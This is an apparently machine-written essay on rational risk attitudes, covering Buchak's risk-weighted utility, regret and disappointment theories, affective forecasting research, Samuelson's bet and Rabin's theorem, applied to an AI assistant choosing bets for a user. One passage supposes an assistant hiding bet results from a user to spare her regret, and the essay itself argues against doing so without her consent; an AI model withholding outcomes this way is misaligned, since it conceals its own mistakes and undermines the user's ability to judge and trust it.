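Expected utility favours B and D, while risk-weighted expected utility favours A and D, the common pattern. Going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.0199 to the weight on an improvement, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. With this r, the pattern appears whenever the larger prize has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of the smaller.

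### How a person pursues her ends

Buchak's defence starts from the idea that decision theory describes how someone should choose means to her ends. Her utilities represent how much she values each end, and her probabilities represent how likely each action is to achieve it. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities alone do not determine a choice. When one action guarantees something she wants moderately and another might get her something she wants very much, she also needs a view about how much a good minimum matters compared with a chance of doing very well.

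On Buchak's account, r measures how a person organises the pursuit of her aims when she cannot be sure of achieving all of them. It is neither a belief that things will go badly nor a desire for less risk. Expected utility theory requires everyone to organise this pursuit by maximising the average, but Buchak thinks people may decide for themselves. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of her 2013 book, Ahmed notes that Buchak accepts expected utility maximisation as sufficient for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary.

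This means that anyone who says only the average matters has to give a reason why the cautious person ought to care about nothing else. Pointing out that the option she turns down has a higher average isn't enough, because she already knows that. The usual reasons come from the independence axiom and from choices made in sequence.

### The independence axiom

Defenders of the independence axiom argue that only one of the possible outcomes will happen, so whatever two options have in common seems irrelevant to the choice between them. They also say that people who violate the axiom value outcomes inconsistently, because the same improvement counts for more in one gamble than in another.

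Buchak answers with an example about trade-offs, illustrated here with linear utility and r(1/2) = 1/3. The worse side of a coin toss then gets two thirds of the weight. Someone with this attitude is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 on heads or $150 on tails and one that pays $0 on heads or $170 on tails, since both are worth about $56.70. But she prefers $100 on heads or $70 on tails, worth $80, to $110 on heads or $50 on tails, worth $70. In both choices, she is deciding whether $10 more on heads makes up for $20 less on tails. Two further comparisons in Buchak's example rule out diminishing utility as the explanation.

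The $10 raises the worst outcome in one case and the best outcome in the other. Buchak compares this with someone who would take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but would not do the reverse. The person with the coin also does not think that heads becomes more likely when it would be bad for her. One axiom of Buchak's theory rules out such pessimism by requiring stable probabilities.

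This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, because ten dollars has the same value to her throughout and only its place in the gamble changes. The answer doesn't prove that place should matter, and it may not persuade someone who finds independence obvious. Stefánsson (2018) examined an influential argument that some have taken to show that refusing an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 is irrational. He concluded that the strongest version of the argument depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should doubt.

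In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) also appeals to how people reason. In MacCrimmon's 1968 study, about 40% of the participants made the Allais choices, but 80% picked the written argument for those choices as the more logical one. In a second version of the experiment, 50% picked it. Buchak adds that people tend to stand by the Allais choices after hearing the case against them, whereas they give up intransitive ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck found the same contrast, but their subjects were even less willing to revise choices of gambles with worse chances throughout, and Buchak's theory forbids those choices too. Reluctance to revise is therefore weak evidence that a choice is rational.

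### Choices made in sequence

A Dutch book is a set of bets that leaves a person worse off whatever happens, though she finds each bet acceptable. Critics of Buchak apply the same idea to someone who turns down free money. The philosopher James Joyce imagined Jacob, who has linear utility and r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers Jacob, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. Another offers him 50 cents to take the opposite side of the same bet.

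Jacob values the first bet, taken alone, at 0.3² = 9 cents, so he declines it. The opposite bet gives him a 30% chance of losing $1, which he values at −1 + 0.7² = −51 cents, so he declines that too. If he had accepted both, the bets would have cancelled out and left him with 40 cents for certain.

Buchak replies that if Jacob knows both offers are coming, he should compare complete plans instead of considering each bet alone. Accepting either bet alone is worth −1 cent, accepting neither is worth nothing, and accepting both is worth 40 cents, so he accepts both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he may miss the money, but he never knowingly turns it down. Buchak had also claimed that once Jacob holds the first bet, he should take the opposite one for as little as 9 cents, and Joyce objected that this is inconsistent with Buchak's own theory. Buchak answers that a bet's value to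 Jacob can depend on the bets he already holds, because they affect how much risk it adds.

Jacob can easily follow his plan, because once he holds the first bet he is glad to take the second. The Allais choices are harder. Suppose a woman has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million immediately. Otherwise she must choose between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Before the draw, planning to take the safe million is option A, worth 1 to her, and planning to gamble is option B, worth 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But if she reaches the choice, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 to her and the million is worth 1, so she now wants to gamble.

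If she foresees this, she will pay a small fee in advance to have the gamble removed. She ends up with $1 million minus the fee, though she could have had the full million by sticking to her plan. The economist Peter Hammond proved a more general result in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it shows that people who do not maximise expected utility must be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist, meaning here that they let what might have happened affect a later choice.

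A defender of Buchak can accept the latter. The woman wanted a guaranteed million, and once she has missed the 89% chance, she can still guarantee it by taking the safe million at the later stage. She would then be acting against the preference she would have if she were starting afresh, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. The argument shows that her original aim can leave her worse off when she cannot trust herself to carry it out, but it doesn't show that the aim is foolish.

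Before the draw, she could tell an assistant to take the million for her, so she would not need to pay the fee. If she later asked it to gamble, Buchak's formula would not settle which preference the assistant should follow. It would help if she had said in advance whether she wanted the instruction to bind her.

### When money is itself a gamble

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different objection, to which Buchak replied in 2017. A million dollars is valuable only for what it leads to. It may buy a house next to a lifelong friend or one with lead in the soil, so even the "certain" million in option A is a gamble over how life will go. Replacing an uncertain consequence with its average utility never changes the result in expected utility theory, but it can in Buchak's theory, because r must apply to the final outcomes.

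Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and r(p) = p², option B is worth slightly more than option A (about 0.900 against 0.887), so the Allais pattern disappears. They found no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ that restored it at a standard deviation of 0.2 or above. At 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 restore it, but a spread that narrow implies a chance of less than one in a trillion that life would turn out better without the million than with it, which is hard to believe.

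One of Buchak's two replies is that the bell curve has the wrong shape. A million dollars mainly protects people from the worst possibilities, so its curve should have a high centre and a long tail of bad results, while the curve for receiving nothing should have a long tail of good ones. If the larger prize is also worth only 1.3 times the smaller, r(p) = p² gives the Allais pattern at spreads up to about 0.17. Buchak admits these figures are speculative.

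Buchak also argues that people treat the Allais problem as a thought experiment in which the prizes stand for things worth having in themselves. They make similar choices when the outcomes are grades or states of health. If people do understand the problem this way, their reasoning is sound for the problem they have in mind, though Buchak grants that they are misapplying that reasoning if the prizes are really gambles.

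That concession protects the theory, but it matters a great deal to an assistant because its users' wealth and lives are uncertain. Suppose the woman's wealth at the end of the year already follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2,000. If the assistant applies r(p) = p² to her final wealth, the coin bet is worth about $23 to her, close to its average gain of $25. A risk function that supports refusing the bet when nothing else is uncertain can therefore support accepting it in her actual circumstances.

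### Redescribing the outcomes

One can also try to make room for the woman's caution within expected utility theory. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that this theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. The general strategy, which Thoma considered as a defence of debiasing, is to include features of the bet itself in the description of its outcomes.

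A simple version subtracts a penalty for a gamble's riskiness from each of its outcomes. The coin bet has an average of 25 and a risk-weighted value of −37.5, so the penalty is 62.5. Winning $150 then counts as +87.5 and losing $100 counts as −162.5, for an average of −37.5. The woman now maximises expected utility by refusing the bet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two worries about this strategy. If any feature of a gamble can count as part of its outcomes, expected utility theory may forbid almost nothing. The theory also requires people to rank every combination of outcomes, including impossible ones such as receiving for certain "$150 won in a risky bet". A supporter of the strategy therefore has to say which redescriptions are legitimate.

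This dispute matters much less for an assistant than the others do. Pettigrew and Buchak disagree about which theory should represent cautious preferences. But if Pettigrew's redescription of the woman's outcomes is legitimate, it gives the same ranking as Buchak's formula. An assistant that accepted either view would decline the bet when the woman's risk function supported refusing it.

### Weights attached to outcomes

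Buchak's weights depend on an outcome's rank within a gamble. Weighted linear utility, a rival theory that Fishburn (1988) covered in a book on nonlinear preferences, attaches a weight w to the outcome itself. The value of a gamble is

V = [p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ] / [p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ]

Suppose getting nothing has a weight of 11 and both Allais prizes have a weight of 1. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 as before, option A is worth 1, B about 0.991, C about 0.011 and D 0.02. These values give the common preference for A over B and D over C, and calculating them doesn't require ranking the outcomes.

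The weighted theory has one clear advantage over Buchak's, which is that a mixture of two equally good gambles is always exactly as good as each of them. With linear utility and r(p) = p², Buchak's formula values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25, the same as a certain $25. But if a separate coin toss decides which of the two a person gets, the formula values the result at only $18.75. The person would therefore pay up to $6.25 to avoid having a coin toss decide between options she likes equally.

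However, the theory violates independence, so it still has trouble with sequences of choices. With the weights above, a person keeps to her plan in the earlier example, where the 89% chance paid $1 million. If that chance pays nothing instead, she plans to gamble on $5 million (D over C), but when the choice arrives she takes the $1 million, because it is worth 1 to her and the gamble is worth about 0.95.

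The weighted theory also gives little support to the woman's refusal of the coin bet. If she values dollars equally and has $10,000, she refuses only if ending with $9,900 has more than 1.5 times the weight of ending with $10,150. If the weights follow a power function of wealth, ending with $5,000 must then have about 78,000 times the weight of ending with $10,000. This is much like the problem Rabin found for expected utility theory. Making the weights jump at her present wealth could avoid the problem, but if the jump moved with her wealth, the weights would again depend on a reference point.

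### Valuing chances in themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, agree with Buchak that caution can be rational, but they reject the claim that r is not a desire. On a common definition, a desire is an attitude that people try to make the world fit. A cautious person turns down bets and hedges her risks, so she is trying to make the world fit her attitude to risk. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that she wants chances to be distributed in a certain way.

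In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, people can value chances as well as goods. Suppose each dollar is worth the same to someone, yet she values a half chance of $100 at less than $50, and so at less than half the value of $100. This violates expected utility theory, in which the value of a chance rises in proportion to its size. That proportionality implies that once she knows she has received the $100, she should not care how likely it was. Stefánsson and Bradley regard this as a claim about what is worth caring about, which goes beyond consistency.

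In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley gives the example of a mountain climber for whom some chance of injury or death may be part of what makes climbing worthwhile. He argues that valuing chances unevenly is common and often permissible.

Stefánsson and Bradley's theory also allows preferences that Buchak's does not. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with no evidence about which. Many people would pay more for a bet that wins $10 on heads if it used the fair coin, even though they think heads is equally likely with both. Buchak's formula gives the two bets the same value. Stefánsson and Bradley say that the fair coin's chance of heads is known to be one half, while the other coin's chance is either zero or one. A person may prefer the known half chance to an even gamble between zero and one. Some readers may count the exclusion of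 this preference in favour of Buchak's theory.

The disagreement affects what an assistant would override by accepting the coin bet for the woman. If Buchak is right, it would replace one rational way of pursuing her ends with another, whereas if Stefánsson and Bradley are right, it would disregard one of those ends. On either account, the assistant could not claim to be correcting her choice of means.

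Their account also gives an assistant a reason not to assume that a person has the same risk function in every area of life. A professional gambler may care only about his average winnings in a casino but be extremely careful with his health, because he can value chances of money differently from chances of health.

### Which parameters to keep

These defences do not cover everything that prospect theory measures. Joyce suggested that the Allais choices come from overvaluing losses and from letting the description of a problem change what counts as a loss. Someone offered a certain million may start to regard it as already hers. Buchak agrees that these tendencies could produce the pattern, and she considers both irrational. She cites Adam Oliver's small study of health choices, in which 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern. Seven of the 14 gave reasons for both choices: two seemed to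 be weighting the worse outcomes, two to have shifting standards of gain and loss, and three to be doing both.

An assistant that accepts Buchak's theory should therefore keep Ana's utility for final outcomes and her risk function. The theory doesn't justify keeping λ, her coefficient of loss aversion, and the assistant should not let her reference point change with how a bet is described. Ana may still have good reason to refuse, since losing what she has now could matter to her for its own sake. But that reason concerns what she values, and the assistant needs evidence of it from her.

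The assistant also can't copy the probability weights from a prospect-theory model straight into r. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the worse of two equally likely gains gets a weight of about 0.58, while the worse of two equally likely losses gets about 0.45. Buchak's theory has no separate curve for losses, so if the final amounts are the same, r can't give more weight to the worse outcome in one case and to the better outcome in the other. The assistant should keep only the weighting that stays the same whether those amounts are described as gains or as losses.

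The assistant should apply that weighting to the best available probabilities. If the woman thinks a 1% chance is a 5% chance, the assistant should correct her false belief. But she may know the chance is 1% and still give it extra weight. Buchak's theory permits this because a risk function can curve one way for small chances and the other way for large ones (review of *Risk and Rationality*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Someone with such a function could rationally buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The assistant should first make sure she is not just struggling with the arithmetic.

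Bets on a fair coin that mix a gain with a loss can't show whether r or λ explains the woman's refusals, because with linear utility, r(1/2) = 0.308 and λ = 2.25 lead to the same choice in every such bet. The assistant can tell them apart by asking what she would pay for an even chance of $100 or nothing, since the gamble itself involves no loss. She should value it at about $31 if r explains her refusals and about $50 if λ does. An answer near $31 would be a reason to keep r and apply it to her whole financial position, including the other risks she already has. If she answers $50, she is cautious only when she could lose something, and Buchak's theory gives the assistant no reason to decline the coin bet.

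## Regret, disappointment and anxiety as part of the outcome

The woman may refuse the coin bet because of how she expects to feel. If she accepts and loses, she may feel regret when she compares the result with refusing, which would have left her with her $100. She may also feel disappointment when she compares the result with what she expected from the bet, which was to end up better off. And if her friend won't toss the coin until Friday, she may spend the week anxious about the result.

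Expected utility theory can treat regret, disappointment and anxiety as part of the outcome. If a person would reproach herself for losing $100, then losing the bet is worse for her than just losing the money, and refusing it may maximise her expected utility after all. How far an assistant should rely on this depends on how bad the feelings really are, which people often misjudge.

### Regret

David Bell proposed regret theory in 1982, and so, independently, did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. If a person gets x when the other option would have given her y, they value the result at

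u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y))

The function R is zero when the two are equally good, negative when she would have done better with the other option, and positive when she is glad she avoided it. She chooses the option with the higher average value.

Suppose every dollar counts the same to the woman, she feels regret but no gladness, and her regret over each dollar she misses out on is as bad as losing a further g dollars. If she accepts the coin bet and loses, her regret is as bad as losing another 100g dollars. If she refuses, but her friend tosses the coin anyway and it lands heads, she also feels regret, which is as bad as losing 150g dollars because she has missed out on $150.

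| | Friend tosses the coin only if she accepts | Friend tosses it either way and tells her the result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 25 − 50g | 25 − 50g |
| Refuse | 0 | −75g |

With g = 1, she should refuse in the first case (0 against −25) and accept in the second (−25 against −75). Fear of regret therefore supports her refusal only if she won't find out what she missed. In *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, Bell (1983) discussed cases in which the result of the rejected option never becomes known. He also noted that people who fear making the wrong decision may pay a premium to avoid regret.

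### Disappointment

Bell published a theory of disappointment in 1985, and Loomes and Sugden published another in 1986. Both compare a result with what the person expected from the same gamble. If m is the gamble's average utility, getting x is worth

u(x) + D(u(x) − m)

where D is negative for results below the average and positive for results above it. In the simplest version, D is proportional to the difference. The value of the gamble is then m − kS, where S is the average shortfall below m, and k is how much more a unit of shortfall hurts than a unit of surplus pleases.

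The coin bet has an average of 25, and losing $100 falls 125 below it. This happens half the time, so S is 62.5 and the bet is worth 25 − 62.5k. With k = 1 that is −37.5, the same value as under λ = 2.25 or under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². With these values of k and r, the disappointment theory and Buchak's theory agree on every gamble with two outcomes. Under either theory, the woman would pay $25 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. Asking what she would pay for that gamble can therefore distinguish a risk function from loss aversion but not from disappointment. To tell a risk function from disappointment, the assistant would have to use gambles with more than two outcomes or ask her how she expects to feel.

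Regret and disappointment are also hard to tell apart. Bell (1985), in *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret*, answered a critic who worried that measurements of regret might also capture disappointment. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, reported an experiment designed to measure the effect of each. A simpler check for an individual is to ask whether she would choose differently if she were certain to learn the result of the option she turned down. Learning the result would change her regret but not her disappointment.

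### Anxiety

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to feelings that people have before they know the result. In a simple version with one period of waiting, the value of a gamble L is

V = a(L) + p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where a(L) is the value of how the person feels while she waits. It is negative for dread and positive for hope. Hope could explain why the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued a 1% chance of $400 at $12. Four of those dollars are the average payoff, and the other eight might buy some pleasant daydreaming.

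Caplin and Leahy showed that such feelings can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose the friend will toss the coin on Friday, the woman can accept until the last moment, and a week of worry is worth −40 to her. On Monday, accepting is worth 25 − 40 = −15, so she plans to refuse. By Friday, her choice can no longer affect the week's worry, so accepting is worth 25 and she accepts. If she foresees on Monday that she will accept, she will worry all week despite her plan to refuse.

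She might therefore tell her assistant on Monday to refuse and to ignore any change of mind. She has a good reason to want this, and the assistant can follow the instruction without deciding that either preference is mistaken. The assistant could also ask the friend to toss the coin right away, because without the wait the same bet is worth 25 to her on Monday too.

### How strong the feeling must be

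The Allais choices show how much work these feelings have to do. Give winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2, as before. Suppose that winning nothing in option B, after a 99% chance of becoming rich, costs a further d units. A person prefers the certain million in option A only if

1 > 0.89(1) + 0.10(2) + 0.01(0 − d)

which means that d must be greater than 9. The feeling has to be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good. Someone who felt it that strongly would give up a certain $1 million to escape a one-in-nine chance of it. The requirement falls quickly if the larger prize is worth less to her. At 1.5 times the utility of the smaller prize, d must exceed 4, and at 1.2 times it must exceed only 1.

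The feeling must also be absent from the second choice. If the unlucky 1% caused the same feeling in option D, D would be worth 0.20 − 0.01d, and she would prefer it to C only if d were less than 9. No value of d could then produce both choices. Ordinary regret therefore can't explain them when the same draw settles both options, as in the earlier table, because in the 1% column a person who picked D has missed a million just as surely as one who picked B. Regret theory can produce the Allais choices when separate draws settle the options, but not with these utilities.

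Disappointment fits better, since winning nothing is a shock in option B but the likely result in option D. However, the simple formula produces both choices only if k is between about 0.99 and 1.10. Most of the penalty on option B then comes from winning only $1 million when the average is 1.09, which is hardly what people have in mind. Loomes and Sugden's theory allows large shortfalls to hurt disproportionately. This is closer to the usual explanation, but it again requires a very strong feeling about a 1% event.

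### Which differences between outcomes count

Counting feelings as part of an outcome again raises the worry that expected utility theory rules out almost nothing once outcomes can be redescribed. If a defender of the theory can adjust the size of a feeling until any violation disappears, an assistant could never use the theory to identify a mistake.

The philosopher John Broome answered this objection in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. He imagined Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem circular. Maurice can break the circle by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down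 Rome.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence therefore succeeds if he has reason to care about cowardice. To treat losing $100 on heads as different from losing $100 on tails, a person would need a reason to care which side came up.

Regret, disappointment and anxiety usually pass this test because they are unpleasant, and they may pass it even when they are unreasonable. If the woman blames herself for an unlucky toss, the blame is unfair, but it still hurts, so she has reason to avoid it. However, she can't give the feeling whatever weight would justify her choice. If avoiding the feeling matters because it hurts, a penalty of 9 units has to correspond to an enormous amount of pain.

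The rule is a problem for anyone who wants to correct only a person's means, because applying it requires judging what she has reason to care about, which is a judgement about her ends. An assistant that refused to count Maurice's fear of cowardice would be disagreeing with his values, even if it claimed to be correcting only an inconsistency. Feelings are easier to handle because the assistant can ask the person about them and compare what she expects to feel with what she later feels.

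### Predicted and actual feelings

People usually know whether an event will please or upset them, but they tend to overestimate how much, as the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) explains. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues tested this with small bets in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), the study Reck and Seibold cited. In their first experiment, 54 people either played a gambling game that ended with a gain or a loss of $4, or watched it and predicted how they would feel. Forecasters expected the loss to affect them more than the gain, but the players who lost were about as happy as those who won.

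The second experiment resembled the woman's situation. Kermer and colleagues gave 51 students $5 each and offered an even chance of winning another $5 or losing $3. In a pretest, 16 of 21 people had refused this bet. The students predicted their feelings, the experimenter tossed a coin, and they rated their feelings immediately and again ten minutes later. Winners felt as good as they had predicted. Both times, losers felt better than they had predicted, by a large margin of about 1.2 standard deviations.

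The losers had also misjudged what they would think about. Of the dozen or so who listed their thoughts, about 63% had expected to dwell on their disappointment, but only 29% did. Three quarters thought about the $2 they still had, though only 42% had expected to.

That $2 limits what the experiment can show about the coin bet. The experimenter supplied all the money, so even the losers went home with a profit, whereas a woman who loses $100 of her savings has no profit to console her. Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly come to regard money they receive as their own, and that these students did expect the loss to hurt. They grant that the gift made the loss easy to rationalise. They also accept that a large loss may hurt more than a comparable gain pleases, though probably less than people expect.

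In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) found that students overestimated how much more they would regret losing a contest narrowly than losing it clearly. Subway riders made the same error about narrowly missing a train. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

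Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, noticed that the losers in that contest had received a small consolation prize and had waited three minutes before rating their regret. They ran a similar contest without a consolation prize. Students made two guesses at the order of seven products by price and submitted one. Some learned at once that they had rejected the right guess, which cost them $10, while others only imagined this.

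This time, people who really lost felt more regret than others had imagined feeling, with averages of 145.5 and 104.4 on a scale from 0 to 225. Those who lost were also more careful afterwards. In a card game, 78% of them declined to risk their winnings for one more dollar, compared with 33% of the others.

The result depends partly on who was excluded. Fernandez-Duque and Landers removed people who doubted the instructions, including 12 of the 30 who had experienced the near miss. Those 12 had reported less regret, and including them would lower the average regret from 145.5 to about 125. In Sevdalis and Harvey's *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), people overpredicted their regret after a failed negotiation but slightly underpredicted it when they received marks for their course work. Sevdalis and Harvey still advised decision-makers to discount the regret they expect.

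How strongly a person feels a loss may also have little to do with her choices. In a review of research on loss aversion, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) reported that people's happiness after gains and losses was unrelated to how loss averse their choices had been. An assistant that has measured λ = 2.25 should therefore not assume that losing $100 will hurt the woman 2.25 times as much as winning $100 would please her.

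### Felt regret, predicted regret or neither

If the woman refuses only because she wants to avoid feeling bad, the assistant should count the regret she would actually feel. Suppose her friend will toss the coin only if she accepts, and she predicts that g is 1. The bet then seems worth −25. If g is actually 0.3, the bet is worth 10, and by her own standards she would have done better to accept it. Bernheim's 2016 test can count her refusal as a mistake.

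But the assistant would need evidence about her. The experiments give averages for small groups, often with only a few dollars at stake, and their results differ on the direction of the error. Kermer and colleagues explain that she may not have learned from experience either, because she would have to notice that an earlier loss was similar, make the effort to recall her reaction, and recall it accurately. An assistant can help by writing down her predictions and asking her to rate her feelings after the result. After several small losses, this record would be better evidence about her than a general finding about students.

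A wrong prediction of regret still matters if it makes a person anxious beforehand. If she expects to feel terrible on Friday, she may be miserable from Monday. The assistant should count that misery as anxiety during the wait, unless it can relieve her by showing her the record.

Ana, who minds losing money more than she values gaining it, would give a different reason for refusing. She might say that she would regret the loss, but she would regret it because she already considers it bad. Evidence that she will feel fine in ten minutes is therefore irrelevant, just as a parent doesn't protect a child to avoid grief. If the assistant has already counted the loss at 2.25 times its size to reflect her values, adding the regret in full may count the same concern twice.

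To help separate these cases, the assistant can ask, "If you knew that losing would hardly bother you afterwards, would you still refuse?" If the person says yes, the refusal expresses their values, and the assistant should not weigh their predicted regret or the research on forecasting errors when judging it. If they say no, the refusal rests on a forecast of how they would feel, which the assistant can check.

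### Regret that silence could prevent

Suppose the friend makes the offer while the woman is asleep, the assistant declines, and the coin lands heads. She will regret missing $150 if the assistant tells her, but otherwise she will feel no regret. An assistant that aims only to maximise her total well-being, including her feelings, therefore has a reason not to tell her.

It would also have a reason to choose differently. In the earlier table with g = 1, refusing is better when she never learns the result, and accepting is better when she does. An assistant that controls what she learns could make almost any refusal look good by planning to hide what she missed. Hiding results would also conceal the assistant's mistakes, which she needs to know about to decide how far to trust it.

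Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, studied how much an expert should tell someone whose beliefs affect her well-being. They showed that a utility function inferred from choices in the standard way cannot answer this question. One reason is that she cannot choose between hearing and not hearing that a coin landed heads, because describing that choice to her would reveal the result.

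She can choose in advance whether the assistant reports the result of every bet it declines, a yearly total, or nothing unless she asks. If she prefers not to know, the assistant can reasonably count the regret she avoids as a benefit, because she chose to avoid it. It should not count regret that it prevents by hiding results from someone who has not agreed to this or who has asked to see them. Her rule for reporting should also cover good and bad news alike. If the assistant reported only the tosses she would have lost, she would soon work out that no report meant she would have won.

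### When the assistant makes the choice

A woman who lets her assistant decide can still regret having delegated, since regret involves the thought that she could have chosen better. Fernandez-Duque and Landers report earlier research in which people underestimated how much they would regret following bad advice and overestimated how much they would regret refusing good advice. If this also holds for advice from AI assistants, a woman who accepts a bet because her assistant recommended it, and loses, may feel worse than she expected to. The research concerned advice that people could have ignored, so it is weaker evidence about choices the assistant makes alone.

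Delegation has less effect on disappointment, which depends on what she expected rather than on who chose. It can remove the anxiety of waiting if she hears about the bet only after it is settled. That would benefit someone who had asked for it, for example by allowing the assistant to take small bets and report once a month. Without such permission, the assistant would spare her a week of worry by risking her $100 without her knowledge.

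## Judging risks one at a time or together

An assistant with standing permission to take small bets will receive many offers, and a person who would refuse a single bet may want a hundred like it. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recounts offering some lunch colleagues a coin toss that would either win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused, saying "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but he was willing to play if Samuelson promised him a hundred tosses.

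### Samuelson's bet

Loss aversion can explain both answers. With linear basic utility, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting, one toss is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5. Two tosses yield a gain of $400 with probability 1/4, a gain of $100 with probability 1/2 and a loss of $200 with probability 1/4. Judged by their total, they are worth 100 + 50 − 112.5 = +37.5. A person who judges the two tosses one at a time values each at −12.5 and refuses both.

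| Tosses | Chance of a net loss | λ = 2.25, one at a time | λ = 2.25, together | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p², together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −12.5 | −12.5 | −25 |
| 2 | 25% | −25 | +37.5 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | −37.5 | +103 | +9.4 |
| 100 | 0.04% | −1,250 | about +5,000 | about +4,150 |

The last column uses Buchak's formula with linear utility, so the question of how many risks to judge at once also arises for a person whose caution has nothing to do with losses. That column fits Samuelson's colleague better than λ = 2.25 does, because he turned down two tosses as well as one. A λ between 3 and 5 would fit him too. For the woman's coin bet, λ = 2.25 gives a value of −12.5 for two tosses judged together and +4.7 for three.

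Samuelson thought his colleague was being irrational, and proved a theorem to show it. Suppose a person maximises expected utility and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he could reach during the hundred tosses. After 99 tosses he would rather skip the last one, whatever he has won or lost so far, so a hundred tosses are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

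The theorem doesn't cover everyone who refuses a single toss. Samuelson warned that a long sequence might be acceptable to someone who would take single tosses once he was richer. The theorem also doesn't apply to the loss-averse person in the table, provided he keeps measuring gains and losses from his starting wealth. He refuses a toss when he is exactly even, but accepts one when he is $100 ahead or $100 behind. Samuelson mentioned such a "corner" in the utility function but dismissed it as a quibble, because a gift of one dollar would move the person off it and his fear of very small bets should then disappear.

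If the person's reference point moves after every toss, however, he is at the corner for each one. He would accept the hundred tosses in advance but want to stop as soon as they began. Under Samuelson's offer, the player had to complete all hundred tosses, and an assistant could hold a user to a similar commitment if the user had asked for that.

The colleague's near-certainty of coming out ahead is a weaker reason to accept than it sounds. Someone who followed the rule of always choosing the option more likely to leave them better off would accept a bet that wins $1 million with probability 0.51 and loses $1 million with probability 0.49. Samuelson also showed that the rule can produce circular preferences. The size of an unlikely loss must be given some weight. Here the worst case is that the woman loses $10,000, which is everything she has, although the probability of this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

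Samuelson suspected that his colleague really wanted to divide the risk. A hundred tosses at $2 against $1 have the same tiny chance of a net loss as a hundred at $200 against $100, and the most the colleague could lose is the $100 at stake in the original bet. The owners of an insurance company divide risk in this way. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles the most it could lose, but if it also doubles the number of its owners, the most each owner could lose stays the same.

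Dividing a favourable bet finely enough makes each part acceptable to anyone with a smooth utility function, because the curve is almost straight over a few dollars. Dividing it doesn't help someone who is loss averse and judges each toss by itself. If he weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.25), a toss for $200 against $100 is worth −12.5 to him and a toss for $2 against $1 is worth −0.125, so he refuses both. An assistant could find out why someone is cautious by offering the same bet at a hundredth of the size.

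### Rabin's theorem

Samuelson's condition, that a person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, is much stricter than it looks. Rabin's theorem in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) uses the same condition to link refusing small bets to absurd caution about large sums. Samuelson's bet can illustrate the argument.

If a person with diminishing utility refuses a coin flip that would lose her $100 or win her $200, the next $200 is worth no more to her than the last $100 she has. Each of the next 200 dollars is therefore worth, on average, at most half as much as each of the last 100. Since each further dollar is worth less to her than the one before, a dollar at the top of this $300 range is worth at most half as much as a dollar at the bottom. If she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a further dollar falls by at least half with every $300 she gains.

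Measure everything in dollars at their present value to her. The next $300 is worth at most 300, the $300 after that at most 150, and so on, so that all the money in the world is worth less than

300 + 150 + 75 + … = 600

Her losses of utility grow in the same way. Losing the first $300 lowers her utility by at least 300, and each further dollar lowers it by at least 2, so losing $450 lowers it by at least 300 + 150 × 2 = 600. She must therefore refuse to risk $450 on a coin toss for any prize.

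The result is strange even if she refuses Samuelson's bet only when she owns between $9,000 and $11,000. A dollar must then be worth at most 1/128 as much to her at $11,000 as at $8,900, which is implausible because an extra $2,100 wouldn't change her life that much.

An assistant that fitted an expected utility function to a person's refusals of small bets would give her terrible advice about large risks. For example, it might use the function u(W) = −e^(−aW), under which she is equally cautious about a given bet at every level of wealth, with a at about 0.0048, just high enough for her to refuse Samuelson's bet. It would then tell her to pay up to $166 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, and up to $4,043 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $5,000, which is an average loss of $50.

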